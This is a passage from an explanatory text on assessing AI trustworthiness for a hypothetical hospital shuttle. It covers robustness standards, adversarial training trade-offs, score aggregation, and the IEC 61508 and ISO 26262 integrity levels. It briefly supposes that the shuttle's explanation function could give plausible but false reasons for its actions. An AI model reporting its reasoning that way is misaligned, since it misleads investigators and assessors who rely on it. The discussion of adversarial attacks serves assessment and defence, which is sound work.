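f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

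This means the output stays the same for every altered image x′ within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original. The distance could be the largest change to any pixel value. If the values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each may change by at most 2, which a person would hardly notice. Testers still have to define "the same". For the shuttle, they might let the detector's box shift slightly, as long as it still marks the same pedestrian.

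Trying every altered image is impossible, since even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 5 to the power of 10,000 variants at this distance, with five possible values for each pixel. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) therefore describes formal methods, which use mathematics to check all the variants at once. Analysts express the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement as a formula, and check it with a program such as a solver. The result is a proof, a counterexample (an altered image that changes the output), or inconclusive.

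Inconclusive results are common partly because analysts have to use approximations for large networks. One of these, abstract interpretation, calculates with ranges of values that include everything the network could output and some things it could not. If a range includes a failure, the analysis may be unable to tell whether that failure can occur. A successful proof covers only inputs close to one image. A global proof would cover every possible input, but it is difficult to state what such a proof should show for camera images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

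DIS 24029-3, whose voting period has also closed, gives up proof in exchange for a wider search. Its methods include the following:

| Method | What testers calculate for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | Recall in normal scenes minus recall in disturbed ones |
| Failure rate | Share of paired images in which adding artificial rain makes the detector lose the pedestrian |
| Violation probability | Estimated probability that a random small change to an image alters the output |

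Testers have to set a threshold for each of these before the assessment, and the system counts as robust if the result is below it. Setting the threshold afterwards would let a manufacturer choose one that the shuttle had already met. Other methods in the draft, such as estimating the smallest change that alters a network's decision, are suitable only for comparing networks.

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) also lists empirical methods: field trials, a posteriori testing (judging outputs after the system has produced them) and benchmarking. In a field trial, the shuttle may meet conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as low sun on a wet road with condensation on the lens. However, it will meet few rare events, and the testers cannot repeat them exactly. The evidence from a field trial is less certain than a formal proof, but it covers the conditions in which people could get hurt rather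 than tiny changes to one image.

### From a value to an observable

Some properties are hard to measure by counting errors. VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, publishes a method for these called VDE SPEC 90012. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) describes its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as fairness is too abstract to check directly, so criteria define what the value requires. Indicators are questions about each criterion, and observables are possible answers that an assessor can check against evidence.

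Reliability is one of the five values, along with transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. One of its two criteria is robustness and reliability by design, which has eight indicators. Indicator R1.4 concerns whether the system is robust against varying environments and outliers, and mentions rain, dust and lens effects. The observables for it are:

- **A:** The system tracks changes in its environment and has mechanisms for adapting to them.
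- **B:** The system does this reasonably well, under a relaxed version of A.
- **C:** The system is robust in only part of its domain.
- **G:** The system is not robust.

Grades D to F have no description for this indicator. Suppose the shuttle detects rain and slows down, but does not respond to darkness. An assessor would probably give it a C. Grades correspond to penalty scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, so a C scores 2, which is then averaged with the scores for the other indicators.

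The assessor can point to the evidence behind the grade, and a manufacturer can see what would improve it. But the 2 is a label for a description and has no unit. The step from A to B may not be as large as the step from B to C. Hauschke and Hildebrandt adopt the view that observables do not follow logically from values, and that people have to make value judgements at each level.

Many of the grades also depend on what developers did, regardless of the result. Under indicator R1.3, a manufacturer can earn an A by justifying its models, metrics and testing strategy and running live tests that cover the domain and foreseeable situations beyond it. The observable includes no required level of performance in those tests. A shuttle that detects only 75% of pedestrians at night could therefore get the top grade for this indicator, and the specification has no minimum requirements that would exclude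 it.

### Levels of transparency

The standard IEEE 7001, published by an international association of engineers (IEEE, 2021), covers a single property and describes "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by some of the standard's drafters, explains the reasoning behind the draft. An assessor can check whether a system gives a particular person a particular kind of information, even though transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption.

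The draft has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups. To reach a level above 0, a system must demonstrably meet that level's requirement. The examples below come from the paper's account of the draft and its worked cases.

| Group | Example of a lower level | Example of a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | 3: a function that explains the robot's previous action |
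| Public and bystanders | 1: the system identifies itself as autonomous | 2: information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | 2: descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: a high-level model or simulation |
| Accident investigators | 2: a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and actuator outputs | 4: a log in a standard format that adds high-level decisions and the reasons for them |
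| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: complete audit trails |

The levels for each group are independent, so a shuttle can reach level 4 for investigators and only level 1 for its passengers. Levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users are not, so a manufacturer may replace the manual of level 1 with the interactive simulation of level 2. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for even one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant", and want the level stated for each group.

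The drafters deliberately made level 2 and above more demanding than usual practice, and some levels required methods still under research. They expected the required level to depend on the harm a system could do. For example, the manufacturer of a shuttle that operates among hospital patients would struggle to justify having no record of the camera images from before a collision.

### Whether a measure captures its property

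A measure is valid if it reflects the property that people use it to judge. The shuttle's passengers and the people in front of it depend on the detector finding each pedestrian at least once while the shuttle can still stop. This is slightly different from recall, which seems an obvious measure of whether the detector finds pedestrians.

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian is visible from 20 metres away. The shuttle needs 5 metres to stop, so the detector has about 35 images in which to find the pedestrian. If it had an independent 25% chance of missing them in each image, it would almost never miss them in all 35. In practice the misses aren't independent, because a dark coat against a dark wall is hard to see in every image. The same 75% recall could therefore mean that the detector finds everyone a moment late, or that it never finds a quarter of them. To tell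 these cases apart, testers have to measure recall per encounter as well as per image.

Ranking detectors by performance drop can put the worse one first. Suppose the threshold is 3 percentage points. One detector has a recall of 99% in dry weather and 95% in rain, so it fails with a drop of 4 points. Another has 93% and 91%, so it passes with a drop of 2 points, although it misses more people in both conditions. An assessor who wants to protect pedestrians therefore also needs to set a minimum recall in rain.

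Local robustness has a different weakness. A proof for small values of ε is good evidence about faint sensor noise but poor evidence about rain on a lens, which can blur large areas of the image and change it by much more than 2 units per pixel. DIS 24029-3 also suggests entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's predictions are, and associates low entropy with robustness. But entropy can also be low when a prediction is wrong, for example when a detector is confident that the man in the dark coat is part of the wall.

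Explainability has no accepted measure. ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes close with "relevance", a ranking of how strongly each part of an input influences the output. One detector may recognize people mainly by their legs and another by their heads, and experts may accept both. The standard acknowledges that experts can disagree and suggests that they vote. A vote shows how many experts find an explanation acceptable, not whether it is true. IEEE 7001 avoids this difficulty by checking whether an explanation function exists, but the shuttle could have one that gives plausible but false reasons. This would violate the draft's requirement that the information be honest, and the assessor would have to detect the violation.

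The available measures of controllability cover only part of the property. ISO/IEC TS 25058 suggests checking whether a control function works correctly, how long it takes, how reliably it works when testers introduce faults, and how many operations it needs. Testers can measure all four for the shuttle's remote stop. But if the operator is watching another shuttle when a child runs into the road, a button that works within a second will not help. A more complete test would include the time the operator takes to notice the danger, which depends on the number of screens, the length of the shift and how often anything happens.

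More functional adaptability is not always better. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 warns that the consequences of this property do not fit on a straight scale from bad to good. A shuttle that learned from its own journeys might adapt to a new bus stop, but it might also learn to ignore people standing there because none had yet stepped into the road.

### When developers optimise the measure

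A measure can also lose its validity once developers try to improve it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. The easiest way to raise recall is to lower the confidence score at which the detector reports a pedestrian. A detector that reports every object as a pedestrian reaches 100% recall, but it also makes the shuttle stop for lamp posts. Testers therefore also report precision, the share of detections that are correct. TS 25058 recommends setting the confidence threshold together with business users, but they may care more about punctuality than about a rare missed pedestrian, so safety engineers should have the final say for an emergency brake.

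If developers try fifty versions of the detector on the same 1,000 scenes and keep the best, part of its advantage will be luck with those scenes. ISO/IEC recommends using different data for training, for choosing a model and for the final test. The 2025 draft on statistical methods also calls for test content that is independent in meaning from the training content, as far as is practical. For example, two images of the same woman at the same crossing, taken a second apart, are different files but provide almost the same test. The draft also requires organisations to keep collecting representative data during operation and to check it against the original thresholds.

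A partial measure is still evidence. Even without a complete definition of robustness, an assessor can reject a detector that finds only 75% of pedestrians at night, and one counterexample disproves a claim that no small change can affect the output. Good results are harder to interpret because they support a claim only about the aspect of the property and the part of the operational design domain that the test covered.

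## Conflicts between properties and the problem of a single score

Even if a manufacturer can measure every property, improving one may make another worse. For example, the shuttle's developers might make the detector harder to fool but find that it misses more pedestrians on ordinary days. Some of these conflicts follow from mathematics, and others come from current engineering methods. A regulator can reasonably tell a manufacturer to remove a conflict only if doing so is mathematically possible.

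### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For each training image, software searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to classify the changed image correctly. The network therefore has to give the same answer for every small change to an image, which makes the boundary between classes more complicated. A network with a more complicated boundary tends to classify new images less accurately.

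*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One method classified 85.5% of ordinary images correctly but only 37.2% of attacked ones. Another classified 81.1% and 50.1% correctly, which is about 4 points worse on ordinary images and 13 points better on attacked ones. The paper's own method improved on standard adversarial training from 82.9% to 83.7% on ordinary images and from 46.7% to 47.9% on attacked ones, so standard adversarial training had not yet reached any mathematical limit.

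Detectors for driving show a similar loss. The defence in *AdROD* (2026) runs several variants of a detector, each shuffling the image's pixels differently, so a printed patch that fools one variant is less likely to fool the rest. In a test with patches on stop signs, it cut the share of successful attacks from 72.8% to 19.5%. But on ordinary images, mAP50, a common summary of precision and recall, fell from 0.562 to 0.424, because the shuffling made the variants miss objects and their false alarms added up.

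A more selective way of combining the variants brought mAP50 back to 0.541, but took about 13 times as long as a single detector. The small computer in the test processed 5.4 images a second this way, about half of what the shuttle's camera supplies. Another version runs the extra variants only when an object the detector was tracking suddenly disappears. It averaged 13.9 images a second under attack, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the detector never found.

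### Whether better methods could remove the loss

Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends largely on how far apart the classes are. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, every test image differed from every training image of another class by at least 0.22 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is seven times the usual size of an attack. They proved that for classes this far apart, there is a classifier that makes no mistakes with or without an attack. They concluded that the loss of accuracy in robust classifiers comes from current training methods.

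*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that if a classifier can draw a boundary of any shape, the best boundary against attacks of size ε lies close to the most accurate one, even when the two classes overlap. The distance between them is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Earlier proofs that accuracy and robustness are incompatible covered simple classifiers, such as those that can draw only straight boundaries.

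This is reassuring in theory but hard to use. For a finite training set, the proof may require as many as 1/ε^(3d) examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000, and no data set could be that large. A detector may still do well with far fewer examples, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

Kumano (2026) proved in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that when classes follow overlapping bell curves, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data.

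An example based on Kumano's formula shows why. Suppose a detector distinguishes pedestrians from lamp posts by two independent cues, width and a faint texture. Width averages +1 for pedestrians and −1 for posts, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages +0.1 for pedestrians and −0.1 for posts, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each cue by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for width and 40 for texture. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy drops to 33% if an attacker can shift the cues by a combined distance of 0.15.

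The best classifier against this attack adds a constant, here about 0.13, to each variance before dividing. The weights become roughly 0.9 and 0.8, and accuracy under attack rises to 81%, but accuracy without an attack is only 86%. No classifier can achieve both 98.7% without an attack and 81% under attack, because the most informative cue is also the easiest to forge.

Robustness scores also have an upper limit. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people classify only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, because the attack changes the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fits. A manufacturer that promised 100% on such a test could keep that promise only if its system reproduced the wrong labels.

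### Safety and availability

A shuttle that stops for every doubtful camera image will rarely hit anyone, but it may often fail to reach the hospital. At 15 km/h the two-kilometre route takes eight minutes, during which the camera takes 4,800 images. If one image in a thousand looks doubtful for no good reason, the shuttle will make about five needless stops per trip. Waiting for three doubtful images in a row would prevent most of these, but it would delay every necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, and the shuttle would travel about 0.8 metres further.

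*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor for a vehicle's perception by its safety gain and its availability cost, which needless interventions increase. *RESCUE* (2026) shows how large the cost can be for robots that a monitor stops and resets when it suspects a failure. In one test the monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and it would have been worth using only at a rate of 1.01% or less. Compared with never intervening, it added a cost of 0.0835 resets per completed task. Because these costs are measured in resets, the break-even rate does not carry over to the shuttle, where a missed failure could injure someone and many more false alarms may be acceptable.

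Lowering a detector's confidence threshold helps it detect more pedestrians but also causes more needless stops. This conflict is unavoidable for any given detector, but the number of extra stops depends on current methods. A better detector or a second type of sensor can reduce both missed pedestrians and needless stops.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. Driverless vehicles commonly respond to uncertainty by slowing down, pulling over and stopping, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a driverless vehicle in Austin, Texas, that stopped near an emergency scene and blocked an ambulance. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was hurt, but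 a shuttle stranded on a road to a hospital could delay a patient's treatment, so a safety assessment has to treat some losses of availability as hazards.

### Security and safety

In Austin, responders had to steer the vehicle out of the way by hand. According to *When Stopping Fails*, San Francisco's transport agency has also reported vehicles that needed complex intervention before anyone could take manual control. These incidents show that taking over can be slow, although an access lock is only one possible cause.

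Suppose the shuttle has a panel for manual control. A lock on the panel makes it harder for a passer-by to drive the shuttle into traffic, but if the lock needs a code from the control room, a firefighter might wait 30 seconds for the code while an ambulance is stuck behind the shuttle. Testers can measure both effects in a drill by recording how long rescuers take to gain control and how many people posing as intruders succeed.

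Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, point out that safety and security "might support or exclude each other". Joint safety and security engineering looks for both cases while the design can still change. For each command, safety engineers ask what happens if it comes too late, and security engineers ask what a stranger could do with it. For the shuttle's panel, the result might look like this:

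| Command | If a rescuer is delayed | If a stranger can use it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The shuttle may hit someone | Passengers arrive late | Unlocked button |
| Move at walking pace | An ambulance has to wait | The shuttle may enter traffic | Key held by the emergency services |
| Change the detector's software | Little harm, since it is rarely urgent | The shuttle may stop detecting people | Full authentication, in the depot only |

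Separate access rules remove most of the conflict, so it came mainly from applying the same access rule to every command. Some conflict remains over moving the shuttle, because a firefighter can forget the key and a thief can steal it.

### Privacy and logging

An investigator needs the camera images from before the collision to find out why the shuttle failed to brake, but the same images show patients on their way to the hospital. The camera takes 432,000 images in a twelve-hour day. If the shuttle keeps only the images from the 30 seconds before each emergency stop, and makes 20 of these stops a day, it stores 6,000 images, or 1.4% of the total.

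This rule discards some of the most important evidence, because the shuttle may not make an emergency stop for a pedestrian it fails to detect. The shuttle could also save the images after an impact or when the operator intervenes, but it would still lose the near misses that nobody noticed, which developers need to improve the detector.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) asks developers to document how much potentially personal data a system collects, including through logging, and to set criteria for the risk that a person could be identified from it. One possible criterion is the size of the group within which a person cannot be singled out.

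Part of this conflict is logically unavoidable, because a log cannot record where a pedestrian stood and how they moved without containing information about that pedestrian. Whether the log also reveals who they were depends on current anonymisation methods. Blurring faces helps, but a wheelchair, a distinctive coat and the time of an appointment may still be enough to identify someone.

### What an average hides

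Few systems will be best at everything, so assessors need a way to judge mixed results. The simplest is to score each property from 0 to 1 and take the average. Suppose shuttle A scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for security and 0.2 for safety. Its average is 0.7, so it passes a threshold of 0.65 even though it is too unsafe to operate near pedestrians.

Giving safety more weight helps, because shuttle A fails if safety counts for more than 40% of the total. But even if safety counts for half, a shuttle that scores 0.95 on both other properties passes with a safety score of only 0.35. Under any weighted sum, a manufacturer can make up for poor safety with good security, and the weights determine how much security is needed.

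In the table, shuttle B has 0.65 for accuracy, 0.65 for security and 0.75 for safety. All the scores are illustrative.

| Method | Shuttle A | Shuttle B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, pass at 0.65 | 0.70, passes | 0.68, passes |
| Half the weight on safety, pass at 0.65 | 0.58, fails | 0.70, passes |
| Minimum of 0.6 for each property | Fails on safety | Passes |
| Profile without a total | The reader sees the 0.2 | The reader sees three moderate scores and has to judge them |

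With equal weights, shuttle A even ranks above shuttle B. The harmonic mean, which low values pull down more strongly, gives shuttle A only 0.42. The choice of formula can change real rankings too. Wang and colleagues report the ordinary and harmonic means of accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10. A method called KD+SWA has 84.1% accuracy and 49.8% robustness, and one called ReBAT has 82.1% and 50.7%. KD+SWA ranks higher on the ordinary mean, and ReBAT ranks higher on the harmonic mean.

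Both of those figures are percentages of correctly classified images, but a safety score and a security score have no common unit. Some scores, such as the penalty points in VDE SPEC 90012, are only labels for descriptions. A person who converts a collision rate into a score of "0.2" is already making part of the decision.

Setting a separate minimum for each property prevents one property from compensating for another, but a shuttle that barely misses a minimum fails just like one that misses it badly. Each added test also raises the chance of wrongly failing an adequate shuttle. If ten independent tests each wrongly fail an adequate shuttle 5% of the time, about 40% of adequate shuttles will fail at least one. And if two properties conflict, it may be impossible for any shuttle to meet both minimums.

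A profile keeps all the information, including the uncertainty of each result. However, it shows that one system is better than another only if the first is at least as good on every property. Otherwise, the reader has to decide which property matters more.

### Why the scores of parts do not add up

Averaging the scores of a system's parts is also a problem. Putzer and Wozniak call trustworthiness and each of its aspects emergent, meaning that they result from how the parts work together and how people engineer the whole system, so developers cannot implement them directly in any one part.

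Suppose the shuttle has two detectors, each of which misses 10% of pedestrians, and brakes if either detects someone. If their misses are independent, the shuttle overlooks 1% of pedestrians, but if both tend to miss the same people, such as those in dark coats, it may overlook nearly 10%, even though each detector's score is unchanged.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts works as specified. For example, a security team might add a check that takes 0.2 seconds to keep attackers from sending false brake commands. The check works and the brakes meet their specification, but the shuttle now needs 5.8 metres to stop instead of 5. Only an analysis of the whole shuttle would show that it can no longer stop in time for someone who appears 5.5 metres ahead.

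### How the Fraunhofer catalogue weighs conflicts

The AI Assessment Catalog of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany, which Poretschkin and colleagues wrote, avoids averages altogether. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessment works as follows:

1. Assessors rate the possible damage in each dimension as low, medium or high. They can skip a dimension with a low rating, except that reliability must always get at least a medium one.
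2. They divide the remaining dimensions into risk areas, analyse the risks in each, and set objectives and criteria. The criteria include numerical targets where possible.
3. Developers document the measures they took concerning the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and its operation. Assessors then judge whether these meet the criteria.
4. For each dimension, assessors classify the remaining risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.
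5. They compare the dimensions and reach an overall verdict.

An unacceptable risk in any assessed dimension rules out a positive verdict, so shuttle A would fail on safety. If all remaining risks are negligible, the system counts as trustworthy. If some are not negligible but none is unacceptable, the developers must show that conflicts between dimensions make the remaining risks unavoidable, and must justify their priorities.

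For example, the shuttle's manufacturer might argue that it has to keep some images of patients to investigate collisions. If blurred images would serve just as well, the privacy risk is avoidable and the shuttle should not count as trustworthy. The catalogue also warns that more transparency can help attackers, and giving people more ways to intervene can open new routes for attack.

These rules are stricter than averaging the scores and more flexible than setting fixed minimums. But the catalogue sets no general numerical thresholds, because it has to suit every kind of AI application, so two assessors could disagree about whether a risk is acceptable or a conflict is unavoidable. It also covers only risks specific to AI, leaving out hardware security, for example, so a positive verdict does not replace a safety assessment of the whole shuttle.

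### The case for and against a single label

A hospital has to decide whether to let the shuttle onto its grounds, and a regulator whether to permit it at all. Both decisions are yes or no. Few buyers have the expertise to interpret six dimensions, and without a common label, each manufacturer can advertise whichever result looks best. Chance and colleagues want metrics that allow people to compare the trustworthiness of different systems. Putzer and Wozniak also use a single grade, the trustworthiness performance level, but they attach it to requirements during development.

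However, a label hides value judgements. Somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for better accident investigations, and the patients in the images may disagree with the manufacturer. A label can also become outdated when conditions change, for example if the operator moves the shuttle to a busier road. If the label depends on a total score, developers have a reason to improve whatever raises the total most easily, which may not be safety.

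A regulator can make a yes-or-no decision without averaging the scores. It can set minimums for the properties that affect whether people get hurt, and issue a label only to systems that meet all of them in a stated operational design domain. Shuttle A would not get this label, however good its security. Buyers can use the published profile to weigh the other properties.

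## How functional safety sets a target and shows that it is met

A regulator that wants to set a minimum level of safety has to decide how strict to make it. Functional safety engineers derive the minimum from the harm that a failure could do, then collect evidence that the finished system meets it. For the shuttle, the minimum is a limit on how often it may fail to brake for a pedestrian.

### From hazard to requirement

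IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety-related system into 16 stages. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) explains them using a car as an example. In the third stage, hazard analysis, designers know roughly what the car should do and look only for ways it can go dangerously wrong. They would include a wheel that comes off at speed but not an engine that won't start. In the fourth stage, they turn each danger into a requirement, such as that the wheels must stay on. In the fifth, they allocate the requirement to the parts it concerns, which here include the hubs and axles. Later stages cover design, installation, validation, operation and modification.

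To find out how much protection the shuttle needs, analysts first estimate the risk without any safety function, as if the shuttle drove its route and never braked for anyone. The difference between this risk and the tolerable risk is the necessary risk reduction. The safety function and any other measures must together achieve this reduction.

Analysts have to make a separate estimate for each severity of harm. Ladkin points out that a regular cyclist is certain to get scratched sooner or later and has a small chance of being killed. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch would leave out the risk of death, while combining it with the severity of death would imply that every regular cyclist is eventually killed. For the shuttle, analysts need one estimate for bruises and another for deaths.

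### Deciding what is tolerable

In the 2010 edition, IEC defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society", and lists laws, regulators' guidance and agreements between the parties among the things to consider. Ladkin objects that the definition does not specify who accepts the risk. When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and people drove anyway. By this definition the roads were safe, even though the police were campaigning to reduce deaths.

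Several principles make the decision more concrete. Haugen and Rausand compare the most common ones in their university lecture slides, *Risk acceptance criteria*.

The British principle is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a phrase that goes back to a court judgment of 1949. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, and those below a lower limit need no further measures. Between the limits, the operator must consider what else could reduce the risk and whether it is worth the cost. Suppose that fitting radar to every shuttle would prevent 0.002 deaths over the radar's lifetime. Haugen and Rausand give about 25 million Norwegian kroner as the value of preventing one death in Norwegian transport, which makes the radar worth 50,000 kroner. For risks close to the upper limit, the British regulator multiplies this value by ten, so the radar would be worth buying for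 up to 500,000 kroner.

Redmill (2013) stresses in *Who applies risk acceptance principles* that, under ALARP, reaching a numerical threshold does not end the duty to reduce risk. Even after the shuttle met its target, the operator would have to fit brighter headlights if they were cheap and effective.

France requires new guided transport systems, such as railways, to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system. The principle is called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*. If the shuttle replaced a human-driven minibus, the minibus's accident record would set the limit. But because only overall safety is compared, the shuttle could injure more pedestrians than the minibus did if it injured fewer passengers. The comparison would also be impossible for a vehicle with no predecessor.

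Germany has used minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which starts from the risk of death due to technology, broadly defined to include work, transport and sport. In developed countries this risk is lowest for children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or one in 5,000. A new transport system may add at most 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. MEM can be applied to a system that has no predecessor, but it does not account for how useful the new system is.

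### The shuttle's target

MEM limits the risk to an individual, but engineers need a limit on failures per hour. The IEC recommends considering the most exposed person and giving each safety function a share of the total risk allowed. On the shuttle's route, the most exposed person might be a florist who crosses the road outside the hospital all day. The calculation below uses illustrative figures.

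| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Additional risk of death allowed per person per year | 10⁻⁵ |
| Share for failures to brake for pedestrians (10%) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Driving time per year (five shuttles, 4,000 hours each) | 20,000 hours |
| Proportion of failures that kill the pedestrian | 1 in 10 |
| Proportion of failures in which the florist is the pedestrian | 1 in 200 |
| Failures allowed per hour | 10⁻⁶ / (20,000 × 1/10 × 1/200) = 10⁻⁷ |

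The target is therefore that a shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path less than once in 10⁷ hours. A single shuttle driving day and night would take more than 1,100 years to cover that time. The target applies to the safety function as a whole, so the combined failure rate of the camera, detector, controller and brakes has to meet it. It also depends on how the operator uses the shuttles. With ten on the route instead of five, each would be allowed to fail only half as often.

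### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A poster by the manufacturer PR electronics lists the limits:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
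| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means the function has to act no more than once a year. The shuttle meets pedestrians far more often, so the right-hand column applies. The braking function's target of less than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour puts it at SIL 3.

A low-demand function on the same shuttle might disconnect the battery if it overheats. If the battery overheats once in ten years and people tolerate a fire once in 2,000 years, the function may fail at most 10 / 2,000 = 0.005 of the times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 2.

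The two columns match because a year has almost 10,000 hours. A function that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten allows 0.1 dangerous events a year, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The upper limit of SIL 1 is a one-in-ten chance of failure in one column and 10⁻⁵ per hour in the other.

The table stops at SIL 4 because the IEC considers 10⁻⁵ failures per demand and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour to be the best that a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve. If the hazard analysis shows that risk must be reduced further, designers have to add another protective system or change the machine.

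### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, does not start from a tolerable rate. Analysts put each hazardous event into categories of severity, exposure and controllability. According to Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, these are:

- **Severity:** S1 for light to moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that people probably survive, and S3 for injuries that they may not survive.
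- **Exposure:** from E1 for situations with a very low probability to E4 for those with a high probability.
- **Controllability:** C1 if people can easily prevent the harm, C2 if they normally can, and C3 if it is difficult or impossible.

The combination determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For situations with high exposure (E4), the grades are:

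| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | none | A | B |
| S2 | A | B | C |
| S3 | B | C | D |

Each step down in exposure lowers the grade by one, so an event rated S3 and C3 is graded D at E4 but A at E1.

People walk in front of the shuttle every day, so the exposure is E4. The shuttle has no driver to brake, and a patient with a walking frame cannot jump aside, so controllability is C3. If most people would survive being hit at 15 km/h, the severity is S2 and the function needs ASIL C. If frail patients might not survive, the severity is S3 and the function needs ASIL D. With an attentive driver on board, controllability might be C2, and the function would need ASIL B or C instead. Lohn expects automation to raise the grades of some vehicle functions for this reason.

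Lohn equates ASIL D with roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and B and C with 10⁻⁷, but warns against treating the grades simply as failure rates. On this rough scale, ASIL C matches the shuttle's target and ASIL D is ten times stricter. The choice between C and D depends on the severity category, so the analysts would have to justify that category with injury data on older people.

Some parts can have a lower grade than the whole function. For example, designers can meet ASIL D with two sufficiently independent parts that each meet ASIL B.

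### Calculating hardware failures

Random hardware failures come from wear or chance, such as a memory cell that stops working. Manufacturers can estimate how often they happen from tests and experience with many identical parts. Engineers then subtract the failures that the system's own checks find:

undetected failure rate = dangerous failure rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage)

Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of dangerous failures that the checks detect. Suppose the shuttle's computer has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and tests itself with 99% coverage. This leaves 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ undetected dangerous failures per hour.

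The other 99% are harmless only if the shuttle detects them and stops in time. If the computer tested itself once a minute, the shuttle could travel up to 250 metres at full speed before detecting a failure.

The function needs its camera, computer and brakes to work, so their rates of undetected failure add up. If the camera and computer each contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour and the brakes 3 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁸, half of what the target allows. If the computer's coverage were 90% instead of 99%, the computer alone would reach the target's limit.

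A failure in a low-demand function can go unnoticed for months because the function is rarely needed, so mechanics carry out proof tests to find such failures. If undetected failures of the battery cut-off occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a mechanic tests it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The average probability that the cut-off is out of order is then about 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, just within the limit of 0.005.

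### Method tables for systematic failures

A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures, and only changing that cause can eliminate it. If a programmer confuses metres per second with kilometres per hour in the shuttle's controller, every shuttle has the fault from its first day. The controller will fail whenever the faulty calculation matters, and so will a second computer running the same software. IEC warns that duplicating identical hardware, which works very well against random failures, does little against software errors.

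Because software has no accepted failure rate of the kind engineers can look up for a memory chip, IEC 61508 instead contains tables of methods for specifying, designing and testing it. The recommendations become stricter as the SIL rises. In the 2010 edition, for example, tests that run every statement in a program are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2. Tests that follow every branch, meaning both outcomes of each if-then decision, are highly recommended from SIL 3. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method should document the reason. Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* explains that the SIL also affects how rigorously developers have to meet other requirements.

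Aviation has a similar system. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives for software at level D and 71 at level A, the most critical (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*).

"SIL 3" therefore describes both a failure rate and a degree of care in development. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that some standards attach no failure rates to their levels.

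### Whether following a process establishes a failure rate

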